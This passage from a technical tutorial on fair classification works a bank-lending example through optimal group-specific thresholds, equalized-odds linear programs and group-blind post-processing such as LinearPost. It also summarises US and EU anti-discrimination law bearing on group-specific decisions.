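The derivation works for any disparity that is a weighted sum of acceptances. If accepting someone adds $w_g(s)$ to the signed gap, the bracket becomes $2s-1-\lambda w_g(s)$. For demographic parity, the weight is $1/\pi_A$ in group A and $-1/\pi_B$ in group B. For equal opportunity, an applicant with score $s$ repays with probability $s$, so the weight is $s/\pi_{1A}$ in group A and $-s/\pi_{1B}$ in group B, where $\pi_{1g}$ is the share of all applicants who belong to group $g$ and would repay. At the bank, these shares are 0.324 and 0.148. The thresholds below apply when group A has the higher rate, with $\pi_{0g}$ denoting the share of all applicants who belong to group $g$ and would default.

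| Gap in | Threshold for group A | Threshold for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | $\frac12 + \frac{\lambda}{2\pi_A}$ | $\frac12 - \frac{\lambda}{2\pi_B}$ |
| True positive rate | $\frac{1}{2-\lambda/\pi_{1A}}$ | $\frac{1}{2+\lambda/\pi_{1B}}$ |
| False positive rate | $\frac{\pi_{0A}+\lambda}{2\pi_{0A}+\lambda}$ | $\frac{\pi_{0B}-\lambda}{2\pi_{0B}-\lambda}$ |

For the equal opportunity gap, the bank again begins by approving the 60 people in group B who score 0.4, now at $\lambda = 0.074$. Group B's true positive rate rises from 54.1% to 70.3%, and the gap falls from 21.9 points to 5.7. At $\lambda = 0.108$ group A's threshold reaches 0.6, and refusing about 31 of the 210 people in group A with that score closes the remaining gap. Accuracy is then 68.2%, compared with 67.0% under demographic parity. The false positive rates remain unequal, at 36.9% in group A and 30.2% in group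 B.

### Running the calculation on data

In practice the bank doesn't have a table of four scores, and it has to estimate everything. The procedure of Zeng and colleagues, which they call FairBayes, has few steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, with no fairness constraint, or take the scores of a fixed predictor.
2. Estimate the group shares $\pi_g$ (or $\pi_{1g}$ for equal opportunity) by counting.
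3. For a given $\lambda$, compute the thresholds, apply them to a tuning sample, and record the accuracy and the gap.
4. Raise $\lambda$ from zero and repeat until the gap reaches zero. The recorded pairs trace the curve.

Researchers also call this a plug-in rule, because the estimated scores and shares replace the true ones in the formula. A bank that needs one particular gap can use bisection instead of a full sweep, because the gap never grows as $\lambda$ rises. The bank tries the middle of the range, keeps the half that contains the target, and repeats.

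Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) prove in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* that values of $\lambda$ up to the larger population share cover the whole demographic parity curve. For two groups, values up to the smaller share are enough. If group B is smaller and has the lower acceptance rate, its threshold falls to 0 at $\lambda = \pi_B$ and the bank accepts everyone in it, which closes the gap or reverses it. If the smaller group has the higher acceptance rate, its threshold rises to 1 instead. The bank therefore searches between 0 and 0.4, and halving that interval fifteen times locates $\lambda$ to within about 0.00001.

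Each trial takes one pass through the sample. Sakata and Fukuchi count at most on the order of $\log n$ trials for $n$ people, so the total running time grows no faster than $n \log n$. For demographic parity, the bank can obtain every corner at once. It computes $\pi_g|2s-1|$, the accuracy lost per unit reduction in the gap, for each person whose decision could change, sorts people by this value, and works down the list, as in the table above.

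Neural networks usually produce log-odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, before converting them to a score. On that scale, as Sakata and Fukuchi write it, the parity thresholds are

$$\log\frac{\pi_A+\lambda}{\pi_A-\lambda} \quad\text{for group A,}\qquad -\log\frac{\pi_B+\lambda}{\pi_B-\lambda} \quad\text{for group B.}$$

Moving along the curve therefore amounts to subtracting a constant from each group's log-odds, which an engineer can do after deployment.

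The February 2024 version of *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, the successor to the FairBayes paper, has two slips that affect implementation. Its general theorem gives the parity shift as $\lambda/(2\pi_g)$, but a corollary gives $\lambda/\pi_g$. Used consistently, the corollary's formula traces the same curve, but $\lambda$ is then half the slope. The bisection pseudocode also updates the wrong end of the interval. When the gap is still too large, $\lambda$ has to increase.

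The successor paper tests the rule on simulated data for which the true curve is known. With 10,000 training points and a logistic regression, the rule reached 73.6% accuracy, equal to the true optimum, when the permitted demographic parity gap was 0.10. When no gap was permitted, it reached 72.2%, against an optimum of 72.7%, and the average gap on the test data was 0.013. The test was favourable because the best rule in that simulation is linear in the features, so logistic regression can represent it. On US census income data with a neural network, target gaps of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 produced average gaps of 0.040, 0.082, 0.122 and 0.158.

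The bank can hit the target gap by measuring the gap directly and adjusting $\lambda$. Reaching the highest accuracy at that gap is harder because it also requires calibrated scores. If a score of 0.4 in group B really corresponds to a 0.3 chance of repayment, the formula underestimates how much accuracy the bank loses by lending to those people, and the bank may close the gap by changing decisions in the wrong group. The bank can first recalibrate the scores in each group. Alternatively, if the scores rank people correctly within each group, it can try every pair of thresholds and keep the pairs that no other pair dominates. This takes far more computation but is still manageable with two groups.

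With more than two groups, the thresholds for exact parity have the same form. The threshold for group $g$ is $\frac12 + \frac{\lambda_g}{2\pi_g}$, and the $\lambda_g$ sum to zero because raising every group's acceptance rate by the same amount does not affect parity. The bank can still search over a single number, the common acceptance rate $r$. For each $r$ it accepts the top-scoring share $r$ of each group, and it chooses the $r$ with the highest accuracy. In the two-group example, that rate is 45%.

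### Exact equalized odds and the groups' ROC curves

Equalized odds constrains both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the first against the second as the cut-off varies. The bank's two curves pass through these points.

| Lowest score accepted | Group A: FPR | Group A: TPR | Group B: FPR | Group B: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
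| 0.8 | 10.9% | 37.0% | 3.2% | 21.6% |
| 0.6 | 41.3% | 75.9% | 15.9% | 54.1% |
| 0.4 | 73.9% | 94.4% | 30.2% | 70.3% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing at random between two cut-offs can give any point on the straight line between their points on a group's ROC curve, so the rates available to the group fill the convex hull of its curve. If the curve dips inwards, as it can when the scores are badly calibrated, the hull bridges the dip. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so, as Hardt and colleagues observe, the available points are those in the intersection of the hulls. The best rule lies on the upper edge of that intersection, which at each false positive rate follows the lower of the two hulls' upper edges.

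At the bank, group A's curve is lower up to a false positive rate of 40.2%, where the curves cross, and group B's is lower after that. Accuracy equals $0.472\,\mathrm{TPR} + 0.528\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})$, so moving right along the lower curve raises accuracy as long as its slope is above 0.528/0.472, or 1.12. The slope is 1.28 just before the crossing and 0.43 just after, so accuracy is highest at the crossing. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 40.2% and a true positive rate of 74.6%, and accuracy is 66.7%.

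To get there, the bank refuses about 7 of the 210 people in group A who score 0.6. In group B, it accepts everyone who scores 0.4 or more and about 32 of the 220 who score 0.2, chosen at random. Roughly 25 of those 32 will default. If defaulting seriously harms borrowers, accepting these 32 may do group B more harm than good, and the equalized odds gap does not measure that harm.

Because the curves cross, the bank avoids another difficulty. If group A's curve were lower everywhere, exact parity would put group B at a point inside its own hull, which the bank could reach only by ignoring some of the information in group B's scores. Performance on the group the model predicts worst would then limit performance on every group. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives the decision-maker an incentive to collect better data on that group, although the incentive helps only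 where better data exist. Equal opportunity avoids the problem because it requires the groups to match on only one rate. If the ROC curves are continuous, each group can stay on its own curve with a fixed threshold.

They also bound the extra loss from starting with an imperfect score. The bound depends on the largest difference, over all cut-offs, groups and outcomes, between the share of people above the cut-off under the model's score and the share above it under the Bayes-optimal score. The expected loss of the best equalized odds rule built from the model's score exceeds that of the best possible equalized odds rule by at most $2\sqrt2$ times this difference. For a difference of 0.02, the bound is about 5.7 points of accuracy, more than the 3.3 points the bank loses by satisfying equalized odds exactly. The theorem shows that better scores lead to better fair rules, but the bound is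 too loose to show how close a bank's rule is to the best possible one.

### Approximate equalized odds as a linear program

Few organisations need a gap of exactly zero, and the intersection of the hulls gives only that one point of the curve. Cruz and Hardt let each group have its own point in its own hull $D_g$ and require the points to lie within a slack $r$ of each other:

$$\max \sum_g \left(\pi_{1g}\,\mathrm{TPR}_g - \pi_{0g}\,\mathrm{FPR}_g\right)$$

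$$\text{subject to } (\mathrm{FPR}_g,\mathrm{TPR}_g)\in D_g,\quad |\mathrm{TPR}_g-\mathrm{TPR}_h|\le r,\quad |\mathrm{FPR}_g-\mathrm{FPR}_h|\le r.$$

Every side of a hull is a straight line, so this is a linear program with two unknowns per group, and it works for any number of groups. Solving it for a series of values of $r$ traces the curve. Each group's solution corresponds to a threshold or a random choice between two thresholds. Cruz and Hardt published the method as a Python package called error-parity. The bank's curve has four corners.

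| Permitted gap $r$ | Accuracy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.4 points | 70.0% | Accept 0.6 and above | Accept 0.6 and above |
| 11.1 points | 68.8% | Accept 0.6 and above | Accept 0.4 and above |
| 3.8 points | 67.8% | Also refuse 51 of the 210 at 0.6 | Accept 0.4 and above |
| 0 | 66.7% | Refuse only 7 of the 210 at 0.6 | Also accept 32 of the 220 at 0.2 |

The accuracy lost per point of gap closed rises from 0.084 to 0.138 and then to 0.274 points, so closing the last 3.8 points of the gap lowers accuracy by about one point, almost as much as closing the first 14. A bank that accepts a gap of 4 points has no reason to lend to anyone who scores 0.2.

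In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a slack of 0.05 removes the need for a lottery because each group's point can then lie on its own curve. With the bank's four scores, the same slack removes the lottery in group B, but the bank still has to refuse about 42 of the 210 people in group A by lot.

There is also a formula with two multipliers, one for each rate. With $\lambda_1$ for the true positive rate and $\lambda_0$ for the false positive rate, the bank accepts someone in group A if

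$$2s-1 > \frac{\lambda_1 s}{\pi_{1A}} + \frac{\lambda_0(1-s)}{\pi_{0A}},$$

and uses the same condition with a minus sign on the right for group B. On the last stretch of the bank's curve $\lambda_0$ is 0.21 and $\lambda_1$ is −0.06. The negative sign arises because group A has the higher false positive rate there but the lower true positive rate.

In some cases no rule of this kind, with one threshold per group, is optimal, although *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* states that one always is for any positive limit on the gap. Suppose a model predicts repayment almost perfectly in a small group and barely better than chance in a large one. With a tight limit, the best rule leaves the large group near its own best point and brings the small group to almost the same error rates. No single threshold in the small group produces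 such poor rates, except by accepting nearly everyone or nearly no one, so the best rule has to make many decisions there at random. The linear program handles this case without special treatment.

### Measures that favour lower scores

Group-specific thresholds are optimal for many measures besides these. Wilms and Heitz describe what a decision is worth to the person concerned with a second table of payoffs, $v_{dy}$ for decision $d$ and outcome $y$. They compare the groups' average benefit, either over everyone or only over people with a given outcome or a given decision. Accepting someone with score $s$ adds

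$$b(s) = (v_{11}-v_{01})\,s + (v_{10}-v_{00})(1-s)$$

to the group's total benefit. If every acceptance is worth 1, the average benefit is the acceptance rate.

Their proof is an exchange argument. If a rule accepts some people in a group while refusing others with higher scores, the decision-maker can accept slightly more of the high scorers and slightly fewer of the low scorers, in proportions that keep the group's average benefit the same. When $b(s)$ is positive at every score, this swap always raises the decision-maker's payoff, so an optimal rule must be a threshold rule, the only kind that leaves no room for such a swap. The fairness measure depends only on the groups' averages, so replacing each group's rule with a threshold rule that has the same average benefit improves performance without changing fairness. The theorem covers any payoffs under which the decision-maker gains more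 from correct decisions than from wrong ones, any degree of equality from none to complete, and Rawls's focus on the worst-off group.

When $b(s)$ changes sign, the best swap can go the other way. Wilms and Heitz simulate a decision that could describe a medical treatment worth 1 to a person who has the disease and −1 to a person who does not. The decision-maker gains 1 from treating a sick person and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without a fairness goal it treats everyone whose probability of disease is above 1/3. When the permitted gap in average benefit shrinks to 0.18, the best rule treats everyone in the better-off group, because treating healthy people lowers that group's average. Below 0.18, it starts to withhold treatment from the people in that group who are most likely to be sick.

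If the decision-maker refuses someone who is certainly sick, it loses 1 and the group's total benefit falls by 1. If it refuses someone with a 60% chance of being sick, it loses 0.4 and the benefit falls by only 0.2, which is twice the loss per unit of benefit removed. To reduce a group's benefit with the smallest loss, the decision-maker should start with the people most likely to be sick. The frontier therefore includes rules with upper thresholds, which accept people whose scores are below a cut-off and refuse those above it.

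This is a good reason not to use the gap in benefit as the measure here, because harming the better-off group reduces the gap just as helping the other group does. If the hospital maximised the benefit of the worse-off group instead, it would gain nothing by withholding treatment from the other group. Anyone drawing a curve should check which way each threshold points, since a plot of accuracy against disparity does not show it.

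To trace the frontier for an arbitrary measure with two groups, Wilms and Heitz try a grid of lower and upper thresholds in each group, pair every threshold in one group with every threshold in the other, and keep the undominated pairs. With 1,000 thresholds of each type per group, this gives four million rules. The theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds.

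It also leaves out sufficiency, which requires the groups to have the same share of accepted people with the outcome and the same share of refused people with it. The bank is close on the first condition, predictive parity, but among the people it refuses, 32.5% of group A and 24.3% of group B would have repaid. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) solves this problem exactly for a finite set of scores that are calibrated in each group. It works out which pairs of the two shares each group can reach, and finds the best common pair with a post-processing step that may randomise.

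### More than two outcomes

Some models choose among several outcomes, for example whether a borrower will repay on time, repay late or default. Without a fairness goal, the most accurate rule predicts the outcome with the highest probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, prove that the best fair rule does the same with adjusted probabilities. They prove it for rules that do not receive group membership, but the attribute-aware version follows by setting the probability of belonging to each group to 0 or 1. For demographic parity, the adjusted probability of outcome $j$ for a person in group $g$ is

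$$\beta_j = \eta_j + \sum_h \lambda_{j,h} - \frac{\lambda_{j,g}}{\pi_g},$$

where $\eta_j$ is the model's probability and the sum runs over all groups. Everyone in a group receives the same bonus or penalty for a given outcome. If a person's probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the adjustments for the group are −0.04, +0.03 and 0, the rule predicts the second outcome instead of the first. A lottery decides ties.

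With two outcomes, this reduces to one threshold per group, because $\beta_1 - \beta_0$ is positive exactly when $s$ exceeds $\frac12 + \frac{\lambda_g}{2\pi_g}$, for some $\lambda_g$ that sum to zero.

The search is harder because there is one multiplier for every pair of outcome and group. Bisection no longer works, but the multipliers solve a convex minimisation problem that standard software can handle. Zhang and colleagues also add a term that rewards randomness, which makes the problem smoother and turns the rule into a softmax, in which the probability of predicting outcome $j$ is proportional to $e^{\beta_j/\tau}$. This rule randomises for everyone, including people whose adjusted probabilities for different outcomes are far apart, so a large $\tau$ lowers accuracy more than the fairness constraint requires.

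They also measure disparity by comparing each group's rate with the overall rate instead of with the other group's. The bank accepts 48% of all applicants, so group A is 12 points from the overall rate and group B is 18 points from it. The bank's current rule would appear at 18 on their horizontal axis and at 30 on a plot of the demographic parity gap.

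## Tracing the curve when decisions may not use group membership

Giving each group its own threshold is illegal in much of lending and hiring. A decision-maker can still trade accuracy for parity using only the other features, but the best achievable curve is lower than with group-specific thresholds, and different people gain and lose.

### The law on group-specific decisions

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Fallah and colleagues note that the common interpretation of the Act rules out using different predictive models for different groups, and separate cut-offs are open to the same objection.

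In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, that changes the regulation implementing the act. The rule removes liability for disparate impact, the doctrine under which a policy that looks neutral can be unlawful because it disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The doctrine had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The ban on treating applicants differently by group remains, but the rule narrows an exception for special purpose credit programs, through which lenders could lawfully direct credit to disadvantaged groups. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains that the rule prohibits or restricts targeting these programs by race, sex or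 religion. The effective date was 21 July 2026, and opponents have asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to vacate the rule.

In Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, the law firm Bradley notes that the rule does not affect disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law, so a mortgage lender may still have to justify its gap. Bradley also warns that a neutral criterion still counts as intentional discrimination if a lender adopts it as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Leaving race out of its inputs therefore does not protect a bank that favours a postcode because the postcode predicts race.

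Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, is more explicit. Since 1991 it has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race norming", the practice of reporting a candidate's rank within their own racial group. If a hiring model's score counts as a test, this provision rules out group-specific thresholds. Disparate impact remains part of the statute, although the president ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give its enforcement low priority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of evidence when they sue under Title VII, which makes it easier for them to challenge an employer who favours a minority group.

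European Union directives distinguish direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its policy is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. It can justify direct discrimination by race or sex only under narrow exceptions. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. In 2015 the court considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. It held that this was direct discrimination if the company's reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin, even though the company had selected a district and not individuals. The EU's AI Act leaves these directives in place.

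### A threshold for each person

Suppose the bank sees each applicant's features $x$ but not their group, and accepts the applicant with probability $d(x)$. Let $s(x)$ be the score, calibrated for people with features $x$. Accuracy is then $\mathrm{Acc}_0 + E[(2s(X)-1)\,d(X)]$, as in the attribute-aware case.

The bank cannot compute the gap person by person because it doesn't know who belongs to which group. However, it can estimate the probability $p_g(x)$ that someone with features $x$ belongs to group $g$, by training a second model on people whose group it knows. By Bayes' rule, the acceptance rate of group $g$ is $E[p_g(X)\,d(X)]/\pi_g$, so the signed gap is

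$$\gamma(d) = E\left[\Delta(X)\,d(X)\right], \qquad \Delta(x) = \frac{p_A(x)}{\pi_A} - \frac{p_B(x)}{\pi_B}.$$

$\Delta(x)$ is positive when the features $x$ are more common in group A than in group B, and accepting such people widens the gap. When it is negative, accepting them narrows the gap. Subtracting $\lambda\gamma(d)$ from accuracy, as before, leaves $(2s(x)-1-\lambda\Delta(x))\,d(x)$ for each $x$, and the bank should accept when the bracket is positive. The threshold is therefore

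$$t(x) = \frac12 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta(x) = p_A(x)\,t_A + p_B(x)\,t_B,$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the attribute-aware thresholds for the same $\lambda$. Each person's threshold is an average of the two group thresholds, weighted by the probability of belonging to each group. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, write the rule in this form. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that it is optimal under exact parity for two groups, assuming that the scores vary continuously.

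If the features reveal the group, one probability is 1 and the other is 0, so the threshold is $t_A$ or $t_B$. Divol and Gaucher therefore treat the attribute-aware rule as a special case of the blind rule in which group membership is one of the features. If the features are unrelated to the group, $\Delta(x)$ is zero for everyone and there is no gap to close.

For equal opportunity, the bank replaces $p_g(x)$ with the probability that a person both belongs to group $g$ and would repay, and replaces $\pi_g$ with $\pi_{1g}$. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends the result to several sensitive attributes by treating every combination, such as each pairing of race and sex, as a separate group. The threshold then depends on a weighted sum of all the group probabilities. The theorem also covers limits on the ratio between a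 group's rate and the overall rate, and on differences in overall error. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. For example, five races, two sexes and four age bands give 40 groups, and the bank has to estimate a probability for each.

### The bank with a postcode

Suppose the bank's application form now records one of two postcodes. At every score, three quarters of group B and one quarter of group A live in postcode 1. The scores remain accurate for every combination of group, postcode and score, so once the bank has the score, the postcode helps it predict an applicant's group but not repayment.

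The accuracy lost per unit of gap closed is now $|2s-1|/|\Delta(x)|$. The bank can narrow its 30-point gap in five ways. (The half-applicants arise from dividing the groups exactly and can be read as averages.)

| Change | Applicants | Share in group B | Price $\lambda$ | Gap closed if the bank changes all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse postcode 2 at 0.6 | 177.5 | 11% | 0.17 | 21.25 points |
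| Accept postcode 1 at 0.2 | 187.5 | 88% | 0.30 | 37.5 points |
| Accept postcode 1 at 0.4 | 82.5 | 55% | 0.33 | 5 points |
| Refuse postcode 2 at 0.8 | 122.5 | 8% | 0.45 | 16.25 points |
| Accept postcode 2 at 0.2 | 122.5 | 45% | 2.94 | 2.5 points |

The bank begins by refusing people in postcode 2 who score 0.6. After it has refused about 125 of them, the gap is 15 points and accuracy is 67.5%. Refusing the rest brings the gap to 8.75 points and accuracy to 66.5%. To close the remaining gap, the bank accepts about 44 randomly chosen people in postcode 1 who score 0.2, and accuracy falls to 63.8%.

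The next table compares this rule with the attribute-aware rule and with a rule that uses the score alone.

| The rule uses | Accuracy at a gap of 15 | Group B accepted at a gap of 15 | Accuracy at a gap of 0 | Each group accepted at a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and group | 68.8% | 45.0% | 67.0% | 45.0% |
| Score and postcode | 67.5% | 26.5% | 63.8% | 34.6% |
| Score only | 64.2% | 10.0% | 57.2% | 30.6% |

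Losing access to group membership lowers accuracy by 1.3 points at a gap of 15 points and by 3.2 points at parity. The effect on group B is larger. A bank that may use group membership halves the gap by lending to 60 more people in group B, whereas a bank that may use only the postcode halves it by refusing people, including 14 members of group B, which lowers group B's acceptance rate from 30% to 26.5%. The two policies are nevertheless close together on a plot of accuracy against disparity.

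How much accuracy a model loses by being blind to group membership depends on how well its features predict the group. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) study models that predict a number instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Their blind method came close to the attribute-aware curve on data about law students' grades and about crime rates in US communities. The crime data has 128 social and demographic features for each community, which probably predict its majority race well. A postcode that separates the groups three to one is a much weaker predictor. Generali Lince and colleagues also observe that a decision-maker with a noisy record of group membership can add it to the features, and the best achievable result then lies between the blind and attribute-aware cases.

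### Why people with lower scores can go first

Near parity, the bank accepts some people in postcode 1 who score 0.2 and refuses everyone there who scores 0.4, because lending at the lower score loses less accuracy per point of gap closed. Each loan at 0.2 does lose more accuracy, 0.6 of a correct decision on average, while a loan at 0.4 loses 0.2. But 88% of the people in postcode 1 who score 0.2 belong to group B, compared with only 55% of those who score 0.4, so nearly half the loans at 0.4 would go to group A and widen the gap. On average, a loan at 0.2 narrows the gap by 0.2 points and a loan at 0.4 narrows it by only 0.06. The accuracy lost per point of gap is therefore 0.30 at the lower score and 0.33 at the higher one.

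The thresholds give the same result. At $\lambda = 0.30$, the threshold in postcode 1 is 0.20 for someone who scores 0.2 and 0.41 for someone who scores 0.4. Low scores are more common in group B, so a low score is evidence that a person belongs to it. Here that evidence lowers the threshold by more than the 0.2 difference between the two scores.

A bank that uses group membership never needs to reverse the order of two people in the same group to satisfy demographic parity, because everyone in a group has the same threshold. Divol and Gaucher say that a fair predictor preserves order if, within each group, people with higher unconstrained predictions also have higher fair predictions. They prove that no blind predictor (one that doesn't use group membership) satisfying demographic parity can preserve order if the unconstrained predictor violates parity and the features never identify anyone's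 group with certainty.

For yes-or-no decisions they use a weaker condition, called envy-freeness. It fails when someone who would have been accepted without the fairness constraint is now refused, while a member of the same group who would have been refused is now accepted. The optimal blind rule generally violates this condition. At the bank, the 20 members of group B who live in postcode 2 and score 0.6 all lose their loans under parity, while about 38 members of group B in postcode 1 who score 0.2 gain loans. The same happens in group A, where 157 people who score 0.6 lose loans and five who score 0.2 gain them. The people in postcode 1 who score 0.4 do not envy anyone under this definition, because the bank would have refused them anyway, but they can still complain that people with lower scores get loans and they do not.

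The theorem does not cover rules that only add acceptances to the unconstrained rule or rules that only remove them. The bank's rule at a gap of 15 points only removes them, since it refuses some people who score 0.6 and accepts nobody new. Envy arises at the bank once the gap falls below 8.75 points, so a somewhat looser target would avoid it.

Changing the fairness measure to equal opportunity also helps. A loan to someone who scores 0.2 then counts towards the true positive rate only if that person would repay, which happens one time in five. Lending at 0.2 in postcode 1 loses 0.54 of accuracy per unit of gap closed, compared with 0.22 for lending at 0.4, so the bank accepts people who score 0.4 first. The bank closes the gap at 66.3% accuracy, compared with 68.2% when it may use group membership. Some envy remains, because the bank still refuses people in postcode 2 who score 0.6.

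### LinearPost

With two groups and one fairness measure, the bank can find $\lambda$ by bisection. Xian and Zhao's LinearPost method solves a linear program to handle more groups, more than two outcomes, and measures such as equalized odds.

Let $r(x,y)$ be the expected loss from predicting outcome $y$ for someone with features $x$. If the goal is accuracy, this is 1 minus the probability of $y$. Let $d(x,y)$ be the probability that the rule predicts $y$, and let $\alpha$ be the permitted gap. For demographic parity, the program is

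$$\min_{d,\,q}\ E\Big[\sum_y r(X,y)\,d(X,y)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \left|\frac{E[p_g(X)\,d(X,y)]}{\pi_g} - q_y\right| \le \frac{\alpha}{2}\ \text{ for every } g \text{ and } y,$$

with the probabilities for each $x$ summing to 1. The solver also chooses $q_y$, a central rate for each outcome, so the program does not have to compare every pair of groups.

Solving the program gives decisions for the people in the tuning sample, but the bank needs a rule for future applicants. It gets one from the program's dual, a companion problem whose solution puts a price on each constraint. LinearPost converts these prices into a weight $w(y,g)$ for each outcome and group, and predicts the outcome with the smallest value of

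$$r(x,y) + \sum_g p_g(x)\,w(y,g).$$

For the bank at parity, the weights on acceptance are equivalent to 0.5 for group A and −0.75 for group B, with no weight on refusal. For someone in postcode 1 who scores 0.4, accepting has an expected loss of 0.6, and adding 0.45 × 0.5 and subtracting 0.55 × 0.75 brings it to about 0.42. Refusing has a loss of 0.4, so the bank refuses. For someone there who scores 0.2, both values are 0.2, and the bank needs a lottery. The weights do not determine how often the bank should accept people who are tied, so LinearPost adds a tiny random number to every loss before solving the program. This spreads the tied people's losses over a narrow range, and the weights can then divide those people in the right proportion.

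The post-processing step needs only the features of the people in the tuning sample, since the two models estimate the outcome and group probabilities. For equalized odds, the bank has to predict group and outcome jointly, because the constraints apply to combinations of group and outcome, such as people of group A who would repay and people of group A who would default.

Xian and Zhao prove that if the group model's probabilities are wrong, the gap can exceed $\alpha$ by an amount that grows with the error. Parity holds if the probabilities are right on average among people who share the same predicted loss and the same predicted group probabilities, even if the model cannot identify anyone's group correctly. At the bank, it is enough that, among people with a score of 0.2 to whom the model assigns an 88% chance of belonging to group B, 88% do belong to it. The bound on lost accuracy weakens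 as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and Xian and Zhao construct a blind demographic parity problem in which the loss matches the bound up to a constant factor.

Xian and Zhao tested the blind method on income, reoffending and biography data. Calibrating the combined model of group and outcome often improved fairness, accuracy or both, but not consistently across datasets, models and measures. Before post-processing, models that received the sensitive attribute were generally more accurate but also more unequal. After post-processing, they reached smaller gaps in most cases, which Xian and Zhao attribute to better information about the group.

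### Why guessing the group misses parity

An apparently simpler method is to guess each applicant's group and then apply the attribute-aware rule. Guessing from postcode alone, the bank would treat everyone in postcode 1 as group B and everyone in postcode 2 as group A. Using the score as well would change some of the guesses but none of the decisions.

Under the attribute-aware rule for parity, the bank lends to group B applicants with scores as low as 0.4 and refuses some group A applicants with scores of 0.6. When the bank applies this rule using guessed group membership, it accepts 55.0% of group A and 39.1% of group B. The gap is 15.9 points, where the bank intended zero, and accuracy is 66.8%. The optimal blind rule with the same gap reaches 67.6% accuracy.

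Guessing each person's group fails because it rounds the probabilities of membership to 0 or 1. The bank treats everyone in postcode 1 who scores 0.4 as a member of group B, but 45% of them belong to group A, so nearly half of the extra loans go to group A. The 100 members of group B in postcode 2 also face the stricter group A threshold. The optimal rule accounts for both kinds of mistake through $\Delta(x)$, which is why it gives priority to the people who score 0.2 in postcode 1.

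Choosing new thresholds so that the guessed groups have equal acceptance rates makes matters worse. The postcodes start with acceptance rates of 40.0% and 54.5%, and equalising them with the least loss of accuracy means lending to about 65 people in postcode 1 who score 0.4. This closes the gap between the postcodes but leaves a gap of 26 points between groups A and B, so a bank that monitors only the guessed groups would wrongly conclude that it had achieved parity.

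Generali Lince and colleagues found the same problem when predicting numbers. On simulated data, applying the attribute-aware correction to a guessed attribute left the gap between the groups' predictions roughly unchanged, while their blind method aligned the predictions. On the crime data, the guessing method had a worse trade-off curve than FairReg, an earlier blind method. LinearPost instead uses the probabilities of group membership without assigning anyone to a group.

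### Whether blindness removes different treatment

Wilms and Heitz examined how blind models behave in practice, using the Adult dataset of US census records, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. An existing algorithm, PF-SMG, trained a series of models on 5,000 people, using the sensitive attribute to measure disparity during training but not as an input. Wilms and Heitz then trained a logistic regression, also without the attribute as an input, to estimate each person's probability of a high income. They sorted the 40,222 people in the test set into 25 bands by this probability and calculated the share of each group that PF-SMG accepted in each band.

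For the most accurate PF-SMG model, acceptance rose around a probability of 0.5 in the same way for both groups. For a model with a demographic parity gap of 5 points, the effective threshold was lower for one group and higher for the other. The transitions were gradual instead of sharp, but PF-SMG had in effect learned group-specific thresholds from the other features. Comparing the two models suggests that the difference came from the fairness objective and not from errors in the logistic regression. Wilms and Heitz call the result anecdotal. It involves one algorithm and one dataset, although the formula for $t(x)$ gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere.

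The bank provides an exact version. These are the shares of each group accepted under parity at each score.

| Score | Group known: A | Group known: B | Postcode only: A | Postcode only: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 57% | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 18% |

A bank that never sees applicants' groups still accepts three quarters of the group B applicants who score 0.6 and one quarter of the group A applicants with the same score. This gap of 50 percentage points is larger than the 43-point gap at that score under the attribute-aware rule. The postcode has nothing to do with repayment here, and the bank uses it only because it predicts the group. Divol and Gaucher describe such a rule as implementing disparate treatment indirectly. They see this as a theoretical explanation for earlier simulations in which blind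 fair models relied on features irrelevant to the outcome.

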